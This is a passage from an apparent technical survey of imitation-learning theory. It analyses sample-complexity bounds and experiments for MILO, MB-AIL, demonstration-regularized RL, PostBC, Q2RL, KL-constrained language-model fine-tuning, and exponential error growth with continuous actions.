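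The first term of MILO's bound accounts for uncertainty about how the environment responds to the expert's actions. If H = 100 and the large dataset lacks 0.1% of the expert's state-action pairs, those missing pairs alone can add 80 to the bound. With 50 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the dataset needs about 14 million recordings of each pair the expert uses before the average ω is low enough to bring the term below 100.

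The second term reflects the limited number of expert samples. With a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, it is about 19 for 1,000 expert pairs at H = 100. It grows linearly with H, which Chang and colleagues present as an improvement on cloning, but Foster and colleagues' later bound for cloning a deterministic expert is also linear and comes to 14 for 1,000 episodes. MILO's 1,000 pairs must be independent, so strictly speaking they must come from 1,000 different episodes. MILO's remaining theoretical advantage is that the second term depends on log|𝓡| instead of log|Π|, which helps if rewards are simpler than policies.

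### The relative condition number

For finite sets of states, the first term is at most of order H²√(C*S²|A|/n), up to logarithms and a smaller term. With continuous states, C* can easily be infinite because the other drivers never did exactly what the expert did. Chang and colleagues replace it with a measure suited to models of the form

s′ = Wφ(s,a) + noise,

where φ lists known features of the state and action, and W is an unknown matrix. Let Σ_E be the average of φφᵀ over the expert's pairs and Σ the same average over the large dataset. The *relative condition number* is the largest value of xᵀΣ_E x / xᵀΣx over all directions x.

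Suppose the next position depends on two features, speed and steering. Half of the recordings have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), while the expert always has (0.6, 0.8). The combination (0.6, 0.8) never appears in the data, so C* is infinite. But the data show the effect of each feature separately, and the relative condition number is only 2. It would be infinite if all the recordings had zero steering, since the effect of steering would be unknown. When every state-action pair has its own feature, the relative condition number equals C*.

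The first term is then at most of order H²·k²·√(d_S C/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. C is now the relative condition number, d_S is the number of state dimensions, and k is the number of independent directions in which the recorded features vary. A similar result holds for Gaussian processes, a flexible family of models with infinitely many features, but neither result covers neural networks.

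### What the missing reward changes

MILO is trained without rewards, so it uses the other drivers' recordings only to learn what actions lead to, and nothing in its training favours copying a faster driver. In exchange, its guarantee holds for every reward function in 𝓡 at once.

If the true reward is known, the learner can maximise it in the penalised model. Chang and colleagues show that the learner's shortfall from the best policy is then at most (6H² + 2H)·𝔼[min(ω, 1)], where the expectation is over the best policy's path. This bound has no term for expert samples, and the learner can beat the expert if the data cover a better policy.

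### Experiments with few demonstrations

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots, with a million transitions from policies that earned 25% to 66% of the expert's return. The humanoid dataset had only 100 expert state-action pairs. The practical version of MILO replaces ω with the disagreement among several neural networks and adds a cloning loss on the expert pairs. MILO came close to the expert on three robots and beat cloning on all five, whether the cloned policy learned from the expert data alone or from both datasets. With one episode's worth of expert pairs, it also matched the expert on Walker2d and the humanoid.

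The researchers deliberately made expert data scarce, because cloning already works on these robots with a single complete episode. The results therefore show the value of extra data when demonstrations are very limited. They also depend on coverage. Chang and colleagues use the quality of the other policies as a rough proxy for coverage, and the next table gives the share of the expert's return that MILO earned as that quality fell.

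| Robot | Original data | Data from policies about half as good | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Removing the penalty made the results generally worse on Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots shown in the main comparison.

Park and Yang's experiments, which include an uncertainty penalty, show that the advantage over cloning shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The comparison uses average scores for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where 1 is the expert's level.

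| Expert episodes | Cloning | Model from a half-trained policy's data | Model from random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

With three expert episodes, the score on Hopper was 0.78 when the runs simulated in the model started from states in the large dataset, but only 0.21 when they started from the beginning of the task. The theory assumes that they start from the beginning. Long simulated runs probably drift into states where the model is wrong.

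### Guarantees that depend on variance

MILO's bound treats the expert's returns as if they could vary as much as possible. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove bounds that tighten when returns vary little. Their learner has expert demonstrations and no rewards, but unlike MILO it can practise in the real environment. In each round, their algorithm, MB-AIL, does the following:

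1. Run the current policy for an episode and record what happens.
2. Choose a reward function from 𝓡 on which the expert has outperformed the learner's past policies.
3. Keep every transition model in a set 𝓟 that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one does.
4. Find the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest return, and use that policy next.

The last step is optimistic, whereas MILO is pessimistic, because practice in the real environment corrects overestimates.

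Scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Let σ_E² be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in 𝓡, and let σ² be the largest such variance for any policy. To come within ε of the expert, MB-AIL needs a number of demonstrations of order

σ_E²·log|𝓡|/ε² + log|𝓡|/ε.

To leading order, the number of practice episodes is σ²(D·log|𝓟| + log|𝓡|)/ε². The *eluder dimension* D is roughly the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which each pair can expose an error that the earlier ones did not. H appears only inside logarithms. For a million reward functions and ε = 0.05, the bound on the number of demonstrations is about 1,660 when the variance σ² is 0.25, its maximum, and about 330 when it is 0.01.

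The variance in Li and colleagues' bound includes randomness in the environment, unlike the variance in Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning, because adversarial methods have to match the results of the expert's actions and cloning only has to match the actions. For a deterministic expert in unpredictable traffic, cloning needs on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL needs on the order of σ_E²·log|𝓡|/ε². With a variance of 0.25, a thousand reward functions and ε = 0.01, MB-AIL's bound is about 18,000 demonstrations. Cloning has the smaller bound unless log|Π| exceeds about 180, as it easily would for a large neural network.

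Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds for any algorithm, online or offline. On their hardest problems, where σ_E² is at least half of σ², the learner needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations and σ²(log|𝓟|)²e^(−N)/ε² practice episodes, where N is now the number of demonstrations. The bound on demonstrations matches MB-AIL's requirement except for the factor log|𝓡|.

The second bound is much weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes trivial when there are many demonstrations, but the first bound already requires many. With σ² = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the learner needs about 400 demonstrations, ignoring constants, and e^(−400) is below 10^(−170). In general, the number of practice episodes that the two bounds together require is at most a constant times (log|𝓟|)², however small ε is. The result therefore does not show that 1/ε² practice episodes are necessary,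 or that MB-AIL's use of them is optimal at high accuracy.

With 64 expert episodes, MB-AIL achieved a return of 5,816 on the humanoid task, close to the expert's 5,885. The best competing method, OPT-AIL, achieved 2,014, and behavioural cloning achieved 343. On Hopper and Walker2d, MB-AIL performed about as well as OPT-AIL with roughly a third as much interaction with the environment. On Walker2d, cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced the return from 4,170 to 705, but halving the reward network had little effect. This fits the idea that rewards are simpler to represent than policies.

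The comparison with cloning is less convincing. Li and colleagues' cloned policy reached only 58% of the expert's return on Walker2d from 64 episodes, whereas Park and Yang's reached 92% from 30. Differences in the experts and networks may explain some of the gap, but a weak cloned policy would exaggerate the benefit of practising in the environment.

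## Reward maximisation held close to a cloned policy

A learner that can practise and also sees rewards doesn't have to work out what the expert was trying to achieve. It can copy the expert first and then improve the copy by trial and error, with a penalty for moving away from it. The recipe has two stages:

1. Fit a policy π_BC to N_E expert episodes by log-loss cloning.
2. Find the policy π that maximises J(π) − η·KL(π‖π_BC), where the KL divergence compares whole trajectories.

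If η is very large, the second stage returns the clone. At η = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The trajectory-KL inequality

Suppose the second stage returns a policy π̂ whose score is within ε_opt of the best possible. The expert is one of the policies it could have returned, so

J(π̂) − η·KL(π̂‖π_BC) ≥ J(π_E) − η·KL(π_E‖π_BC) − ε_opt.

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the one on the left keeps the inequality true. Rearranging gives

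J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ η·KL(π_E‖π_BC) + ε_opt.

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, prove this in a form that adds the expert's own shortfall from the best policy.

The bound contains no separate term for the unfamiliar states that π̂ reaches, because any compounding errors already lower J(π̂), which the second stage can measure by running the policy. The penalty uses the divergence from the learner to the clone, whereas the divergence that remains in the bound is from the expert to the clone. Log-loss cloning minimises an estimate of this second divergence, up to a constant.

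With H = 100 and a KL divergence of 0.001 per step, the trajectory KL is 0.1. For η = 1, the gap after the second stage is at most 0.1 + ε_opt, out of a possible 100. For the clone alone, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 100 × √(0.1/2), or about 22. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the second stage, because ε_opt could easily be larger than 0.1 and the clone has a tighter bound if the expert is deterministic. In that case, a trajectory KL of 0.1 means that the clone departs from the expert in at most 1 − e^(−0.1) of episodes, about 9.5%, so its gap is at most about 9.5.

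For the toy car, the exact optimum of the second stage gives each action a probability proportional to π_BC(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/η), where Q is future rewards minus future penalties. The clone turns out of the lane 10% of the time and has a gap of 0.29. At η = 1, the optimum turns out of the lane 1.6% of the time at the first step and 3.9% at the second, and its gap is 0.07, against a bound of 0.32. On the verge, however, the optimum still always holds the wheel straight and never gets back to the lane. The clone gives turning zero probability there, so the penalty for turning would be infinite at any value of η.

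### What the second stage needs

An offline learner can't measure J(π̂), so it has to use an estimate Ĵ from a critic or a model. This adds two more terms to the bound, the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the expert's performance and the amount by which it overestimates that of π̂. Expert data can limit the first term, but the second depends on states that π̂ visits and the expert may not, so the bound is again subject to distribution shift.

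The penalty gives limited protection against this. The penalty is zero for the clone, so at the optimum KL(π̂‖π_BC) is at most the estimated improvement over the clone divided by η. If a faulty critic estimates an improvement of 20 and η is 1, the KL can be as large as 20, and Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the KL reaches 2. Using that inequality to guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1 between the trajectories requires a KL of at most 0.02, and therefore an η of at least 1,000. In the running example, η·KL(π_E‖π_BC) is then at least 100, which makes the bound vacuous.

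For a learner that can practise, the problem is instead that the second stage becomes harder as η shrinks. With a penalty, a small error in the estimated values moves the best policy only slightly, and an error of size e causes a loss of about e²/(2η) in a single decision. For e = 0.1, this loss is 0.005 at η = 1 but 0.5 at η = 0.01. The same error could cause a loss of at most 0.2 with no penalty, so regularising does not improve the bound at the smaller η.

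### How much practice the demonstrations save

Tiapkin and colleagues turn this trade-off into a count of practice episodes. For finite sets of states and actions, their clone gives action a the probability

(N(s,a) + 1) / (N(s) + |A|),

where N(s) is the number of times state s appears at that step of the recordings and N(s,a) is the number of times the expert chose a there. The added 1 keeps every probability above zero. Without it, a single expert action missing from the recordings would make the KL infinite. The trajectory KL is then at most of order S|A|H/N_E, and no method can improve on that order except by logarithmic factors. With 50 states, two actions, H = 100 and 100,000 demonstrations, this comes to 0.1, the figure used above. The published bound with its constants and logarithms comes to about 322, so 0.1 is useful only as a guide to scaling.

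For the second stage they use an algorithm called UCBVI-Ent+, which keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every action's value. It plans with the upper estimates, and at one random step of most practice episodes it tries the action whose two estimates are furthest apart. To get within ε of the best regularised score, it needs on the order of H⁵S²|A|/(ηε) episodes. Making η·KL(π_E‖π_BC) about equal to ε requires an η of order εN_E/(S|A|H), and substituting that gives

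H⁶S³|A|²/(N_E·ε²)

practice episodes. Twice as many demonstrations therefore halve the practice needed. The result requires an expert within ε/2 of the best policy, and the learner must observe rewards while it practises. A second version replaces the finite state set with d known features, and needs on the order of H⁶d³/(N_E·ε²) episodes. It assumes that rewards, transition probabilities and the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities (up to normalisation) are all linear in those features.

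The other factors are so large that they mostly offset the benefit. In Tiapkin and colleagues' comparison, learning from rewards with no demonstrations takes on the order of S|A|H³/ε² episodes. The combined bound is smaller only if N_E exceeds H³S²|A|, which is 5 billion demonstrations in the example. But cloning alone comes within about ε of the expert after S|A|H³/ε² demonstrations, or 100 million for ε = 1. So at ε = 1 the combined bound is never the best of the three, however many demonstrations there are. At ε = 0.1 it is the best only between 5 and 10 billion demonstrations. All of these are upper bounds without constants, and a sharper analysis might well widen that range. The theorem establishes how the number of reward-learning episodes scales with demonstrations, but not that the two stages together beat either one alone on a problem of realistic size.

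### Preferences instead of rewards

Often nobody can write down the reward, but people can say which of two episodes they prefer. For this case, Tiapkin and colleagues draw both episodes from the clone, fit a reward function to these preferences and run the second stage on the fitted reward. The practice bound keeps the same order, and the method needs no explicit pessimism about the fitted reward. One condition is that the number of demonstrations times the number of comparisons is at least of order ζ²H²S²|A|²/ε².

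In the standard model, the probability of preferring one episode to another is a logistic function of the difference in their returns, and the constant ζ is one divided by the smallest slope of that function over the possible differences. If returns can differ by 100, ζ is about e^100 and no dataset could be large enough. This is because almost everyone picks an episode that is far better than the other, so their choices provide very little information about how much better it is. If the total reward is at most 1, ζ is about 5.

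Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, clones the expert, estimates the transition probabilities from the same recordings, and keeps only policies whose predicted trajectories lie within a certain Hellinger distance of the clone's. In each of T rounds it picks two of the remaining policies about which it is most uncertain, runs both and asks for a preference. The regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds, is at most of order

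√T·√log(1 + T/N_E) + √(T/(N_E·γ_min)).

Here γ_min is the expert's smallest nonzero probability of visiting a state-action pair. For 1,000 rounds, the first term is about 49 with 100 demonstrations, 9.8 with 10,000 and 1.0 with a million.

The theory assumes that the expert is the best policy, so the regret of running the clone alone would also approach zero as demonstrations accumulate. For 50 states, two actions, H = 100 and 95% confidence, the hard limit excludes no policy until there are at least 30 million demonstrations, because until then the permitted distance exceeds √2, the largest possible Hellinger distance. Macuglia and colleagues carry the limit over to the preference stage with an inequality that has no factor for S, |A| or H, although the permitted distance depends on all three.

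In the BRIDGE experiments, the size of the limit had to be tuned, because a limit that was too large constrained the search too little and one that was too small could exclude the best policy. BRIDGE had lower regret than both cloning and preference learning from scratch on two small discrete tasks and two simulated robots, averaged over 20 random seeds on each.

### Clones that omit what the expert does

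The toy car's failure to leave the verge is an example of a general problem. If an expert takes some action 1% of the time in a given state, and that state appears 50 times in the recordings, there is a 61% chance that the recordings never include the action there. A clone that copies observed frequencies will then never take that action in that state, and neither will a policy that improves by running the clone and keeping what works.

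*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any ε up to 1/8, there are tasks where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, at least half of all datasets produce a clone that lacks an essential action. A policy restricted to that clone's actions cannot come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, however long it trains.

Adding a little random noise in every state restores the missing actions, but it also makes the policy worse in states where the clone was already right. Wagenmaker and colleagues add randomness only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. Under a uniform prior over demonstrators, the posterior mean policy is (N(s,a) + 1)/(N(s) + |A|), the same formula that Tiapkin and colleagues use to keep the KL finite. Posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC) mixes this policy with the ordinary clone and gives the posterior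 mean a weight of about min(1/H, 1/|A|).

With five actions and a weight of 0.01, the mixture gives each unseen action a probability of 0.04% in a state recorded 20 times, always with the same action. If the expert takes one of those unseen actions 1% of the time, the KL divergence in that state is 0.024 rather than infinite. In a state recorded 10,000 times with a single action, the other four actions together get a probability of 0.0004%. Uniform noise with the same weight would give them 0.8%, enough to cause at least one random departure in 55% of 100-step episodes.

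In finite problems, PostBC's expected gap is of the same order as the ordinary clone's. PostBC gives actions that the demonstrator rarely takes at least about 1/(|A| + H) of the demonstrator's probability, up to logarithmic factors. No method with an equally good gap can guarantee much more than 1/|A| of that probability.

For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues train an ensemble of networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. They then train a diffusion policy on the recorded actions plus noise of that size. One kind of fine-tuning trains a critic on 2,000 practice episodes, then samples several actions from the clone at each step and takes the one the critic rates highest. This keeps the policy near the clone without an explicit penalty, since choosing the best of n samples makes no action more than n times as likely as under the clone.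 The next table gives success rates in per cent before and after this fine-tuning.

| Simulated task | Clone, before | PostBC, before | Clone, after | Clone with uniform noise, after | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Move a can | 43.1 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

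PostBC did not noticeably reduce performance before fine-tuning, and it helped most on the kitchen tasks, where a single policy had to learn all the tasks. In a test on a real robot arm, with only ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot, 100 practice episodes increased the ordinary clone's successes from 3 to 5 out of 20, and PostBC's from 7 to 13. With 20 trials each, these differences are suggestive at best.

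On the cube task, PostBC helped by providing better actions to choose from at the end, not by improving the practice data. This doesn't fit the explanation that PostBC helps by exploring more widely. Collecting practice data with the ordinary clone and then proposing actions with PostBC scored 82.7%, as good as using PostBC throughout. The reverse combination scored 29.4%.

### Switching between the clone and a new policy

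A penalty pulls the learner towards the clone in every state, including those where the clone is bad. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, let a robot choose between the two policies at each step. Their method, Q2RL, first runs the clone for a few episodes to estimate its value V(s), and then computes a value for each action:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α·log π_BC(a|s) + α·(entropy of π_BC in s).

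The entropy measures how much the clone varies its actions. The formula follows from assuming that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The robot keeps a frozen copy of this critic to rate the clone's proposed action and trains a second copy to rate the new policy's. At each step, it executes the higher-rated action.

If both ratings were exact values of taking the action and then following the clone, this rule could never do worse than the clone, by the learner's-states form of the performance difference lemma with the clone in place of the expert. But the ratings are only estimates. The formula derives value from how often the clone takes each action, so if the clone goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, left scores 2.2 higher at α = 1, the setting in the experiments. The two routes might be equally good, and if success is worth 1 and failure 0, their true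 values can differ by at most 1.

Q2RL nevertheless worked well on a real robot arm. The clones learned from 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, and Q2RL then practised for at most two and a half hours while a person supplied the reward signal and reset the scene. The success rate rose to 100% on inserting a peg, 1.4 times the clone's rate. It was 3.75 times the clone's on assembling pipes, and double on sorting parts from bins that held more objects than in the demonstrations. The main competitor also switches between two policies, but rates both with a single, randomly initialised critic. On the peg task, it matched Q2RL when it had the demonstrations to learn from and never succeeded without them. It failed on both harder tasks.

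When the researchers removed the separate ratings in simulation, performance fell sharply. With the ratings in place, starting the second critic from the formula instead of random values made little difference to the final result. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the switching than for the formula. Dodeja and colleagues also add a cloning loss to the new policy's training. They say this loss occasionally prevents a perfect success rate, but credit it in part for smoother and safer movements. Q2RL had no safety faults during practice, while the competitor twice pressed on the board hard enough to make the robot shut down. Q2RL does not yet work with the diffusion policies used in the PostBC experiments, because the formula requires the clone's action probabilities.

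### Supervised and reward losses for language models

When a language model writes an answer, each token is an action and the state is the text so far. The model can generate its own trajectories without a simulator, so collecting training data is easy as long as something can score the results. The usual pipeline has the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

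The supervised stage matters because rewards usually arrive only at the end. If an answer takes 20 correct steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on examples first raises that chance to 90%, it succeeds about one time in eight. *UFT* (2025) proves that learning from final rewards alone can require a number of samples exponential in the length of the reasoning, whereas training on examples and rewards together requires only a polynomial number.

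How much the KL penalty matters depends on the reward. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the penalty keeps the learner near answers that the reward model can score reliably. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the penalty no longer serves this purpose when a program can check both correctness and length. They drop the penalty and simplify the reward, which reduces the method to supervised training on those of the model's own answers that are both correct and short. This shortened the reasoning by up to 80% while maintaining accuracy. The inequality at the start of this section supports their argument. With an exact reward and a perfect optimiser, the bound is smallest at η = 0, so the only remaining reason for a penalty is to make the optimisation easier.

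In *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep both losses active throughout training. Their method, SeTPO, trains small models to call external tools such as a weather service. The student makes four attempts at each task and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If an attempt scores below a threshold, a larger teacher model also rates each of its tokens and gives extra credit to those to which it assigns a higher probability than the student does. Training also includes a supervised loss on the teacher's answers, with a weight of 0.1.

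Their theorem concerns an idealised version. For a single prompt, let q be the teacher's distribution over answers y and R(y) the reward. The student's distribution p maximises

𝔼_p[R] − a·KL(p‖q) − b·KL(q‖p).

The first penalty discourages answers that the teacher would rarely give, and the second discourages dropping answers that the teacher does give. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Gao and colleagues prove that the best p earns at least as much reward as the teacher on average, and that

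b/(b + Δ) ≤ p(y)/q(y) ≤ e^(Δ/a) for every answer y.

The first claim follows from the comparison used for the trajectory-KL inequality. The student could choose p = q and pay no penalty, so the best p must earn at least as much as the teacher. For the second, write u for p(y)/q(y). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

R(y) − ν = a·log u + b·(1 − 1/u),

where ν is a constant between the lowest and highest rewards. The left side is therefore never below −Δ. If u is less than 1, both terms on the right are negative, so b(1/u − 1) is at most Δ, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit comes from the other term in the same way.

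Rewards in the experiments range from −3 to 4, so Δ is 7. With the training weights a = 1 and b = 0.1, the student's probability of giving each answer is guaranteed to be only at least 1.4% of the teacher's. Keeping the term that the proof discards raises this to 2.8%. The upper limit allows an answer to become about 1,100 times as likely as it was under the teacher. The first penalty alone would guarantee e^(−7), or 0.09%, so the supervised term adds protection, but not much at this weight.

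The theorem also leaves out most of what makes the training difficult. It assumes that the student can represent any distribution, and does not account for the threshold, the comparison within groups, the limits on each update or the finite data. It also assumes that q gives every answer some probability and serves as the reference for both penalties. In the experiments, however, the supervised data contain only one answer per prompt, generated by the teacher always choosing its most likely next token.

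Benchmark scores show how much these omissions matter. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on two tests of tool use.

| Student and test | Supervised only | Reward only | Supervised, then reward | SeTPO | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, BFCL-v4 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| 1.5 billion, BFCL-v4 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 30.7 |
| 3 billion, BFCL-v4 | 14.3 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 32.9 |
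| 0.5 billion, API-Bank | 32.7 | 45.7 | 34.5 | 46.1 | 62.1 |
| 1.5 billion, API-Bank | 58.1 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion, API-Bank | 57.3 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 62.5 |

SeTPO had the best student score in every row, although Gao and colleagues trained each configuration only once and some of the margins are tiny. The ideal student always gets at least as much reward as its teacher, but the trained student beat its teacher in only one of the six rows. Test accuracy, however, is not quite the reward in the theorem. A stronger teacher didn't always help. With a teacher of 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the smallest student's score fell from 19.0 to 12.9 on BFCL-v4 and from 46.1 to 31.2 on API-Bank. One likely reason is the realisability problem, since the small student may be unable to represent what the larger teacher does.

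Both losses contributed to the smallest student's results. Without the supervised loss, its API-Bank score fell to 37.4, and during training it stopped following the required answer format, although its tool calls became more accurate. Without the teacher's ratings, it scored 39.4. It scored 39.5 when those ratings were applied to every attempt, including the good ones, so holding the student close to its teacher helped mainly when the student's attempts failed.

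## Errors that grow exponentially when actions are continuous

A good copy of a language model can match the original exactly for a long time because each token comes from a finite list, but a learner with finitely many examples will almost never exactly reproduce a real-valued action such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. The learner sees n states z between 0 and 1, each with the expert's exact action, and knows that the action never changes faster than z. It can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but its probability of disagreeing with the expert in a new state remains 1 however large n is.

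When ε = 1, the bound H²ε and the horizon-free bounds for log-loss cloning are all vacuous. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but it introduces an action error that can grow during the episode.

A more useful measure is the average distance e between the learner's and the expert's actions on the expert's states. Suppose that changing one action by a distance x changes Q^π̂ by at most Kx. The expert's-states form of the performance difference lemma then gives a gap of at most KHe. K can itself grow exponentially with the horizon H, so this bound can too, and K can increase the critic-error slope L in the TD3+BC bound in the same way.

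### Stable and unstable systems

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and let u be a steering correction. In one system the next position is 0.5x + u, and in another it is 2x + u. If a steering error puts the car 0.01 off centre and u is 0 from then on, ten steps later the car is about 0.00001 off centre in the first system and 10.24 in the second.

A policy can reverse either outcome. In the second system, the correction u = −1.5x halves the distance at every step, so the error shrinks towards zero. In the first, the poorly chosen correction u = 1.5x doubles the distance at every step. Engineers distinguish *open-loop* stability, which concerns the system when the actions are fixed in advance, from *closed-loop* stability, which concerns the system together with a policy that reacts to the state.

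Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability. Take any two runs of a system, with states x_t and y_t and actions u_t and v_t. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖x_{t+1} − y_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t‖x₁ − y₁‖ + C · Σ_{j≤t} ρ^(t−j)‖u_j − v_j‖.

The effect of any past difference therefore fades exponentially. For closed-loop stability, u_j and v_j are disturbances added to the policy's own actions.

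If the learner's own closed loop is stable, cloning is safe. For rewards between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the state and action do, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ C(2 + L_π)/(1−ρ) · He,

where L_π is the most that the learner's action changes per unit of change in the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9, L_π = 1, H = 100 and e = 0.001, the gap is at most 3. But a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't check this condition, and it doesn't follow from the stability of the expert's closed loop.

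### The lower bound

The main theorem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* concerns problems that look easy because the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The learner must return a *simple* policy, meaning its average action is a smooth function of the current state and any randomness is the same in every state. Smooth deterministic policies qualify, and so do policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size, a common choice.

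Let ε_n be the total action error per episode that a good learner can reach on the expert's states from n demonstrations, up to a constant. In the theorem it shrinks like a power of n, for example 1/n. For every algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family has an expected gap of at least

c · min{ 1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M·L_π²) },

where M limits the curvature of the policy and c is a constant. The factor 1.05^H is about 132 at H = 100 and 17,300 at H = 200. It overtakes H, the factor that multiplies the total error in the classical bound, at about 93 steps. If ε_n = 1/n, every 14 extra steps double the number of demonstrations needed to keep the first term constant.

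The second term does not grow with H, so the theorem does not show that a learner loses most of its reward over a long episode.

### Two systems that produce the same recordings

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart, described here for one choice of the free parameter. The state has coordinates p and q, and the action has coordinates u and v.

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
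| System A | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.6p + 0.2q + v |
| System B | −0.9p + 0.6q + u | 0.2q + v |

Without control input, both systems settle to zero. If the recordings contain only states with p = 0, the two systems produce identical data, because the expert in either system chooses u = −0.6q and v = 0 in those states, which keeps p at zero.

A learner that copies this action also cancels the 0.6q term. That term kept p from growing in system A, because a positive p pushes q down and a negative q then pulls p back. Without it, the growth of p depends only on how the learner responds to p. If the learner adds a correction of ap to u, each step multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. These multipliers always differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. Choosing a = −0.25 minimises the larger growth rate, but errors still grow by 15% per step in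 both systems. An error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

In the full construction, the first error arises because some episodes start in a separate region. The expert's action there follows a complicated function that the learner can estimate only to within about ε_n, and any mistake pushes p away from zero. Doing nothing afterwards would be stable in either system, but the learner would then fail to copy the expert in states that the recordings cover, which accounts for the second term of the bound. Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is nearly linear close to p = 0, where the argument about multipliers applies.

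### Why rewards do not help

The theorem restricts the learned policy, not the method used to find it. It therefore covers offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning as well as cloning, provided that the learner has only expert data and cannot try actions in the environment. The reward function is the same in every problem of the family, so knowing it doesn't help the learner identify which problem it faces. The expert loses no reward in the recordings, so the recorded rewards don't distinguish system A from system B either.

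A critic would need data on what happens when p is not zero, but no recording contains such a state. The coverage coefficient relative to the expert is nevertheless 1, its best possible value. Recordings of worse drivers could help by showing how the system responds to a nonzero p. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much of this data a learner needs. A learner given the dynamics could also avoid the problem by considering only policies that are stable under them.

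### Policies and data that escape

Each restriction on the policy is necessary for this construction. Consider a simpler problem in which the next position is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth deterministic reaction to x makes errors grow in at least one of the two cases. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this:

- A policy with memory can act once, see which way x moves, and cancel the motion from then on.
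- A policy with state-dependent randomness can choose u = 1.5x or u = −1.5x by tossing a coin. Each step either triples the error or removes it completely. If the initial error is 0.001 and the loss at any step cannot exceed 1, the expected loss peaks at about 0.011 after six steps.
- A deterministic policy that is not smooth can divide the distances from zero into bands and alternate between the two reactions from band to band. A wrong reaction carries x into a neighbouring band, where the other reaction removes the error. The error never grows more than ninefold.

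These tricks do not work if the system is unstable without the expert's control. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order min{2^H·ε_n, 1} on the gap of every algorithm, whatever kind of policy it returns. The proof requires the state to have at least about 61 dimensions when H is 1,000.

Better data can still help. If the expert's states are spread out with a smooth probability density and the expert's closed loop is stable, plain cloning with a smooth policy has a gap of at most order H times its total action error, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. The recordings of systems A and B lack this spread because they never leave p = 0.

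Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their hard system. During one run of ordinary cloning, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error when the policy controlled the system rose. Random actions that ignored the state did better than all the learned policies, because the effects of random disturbances die out in a stable system. Among the learned policies, diffusion models did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when they executed four or eight actions at a time.

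### Executing several actions without looking

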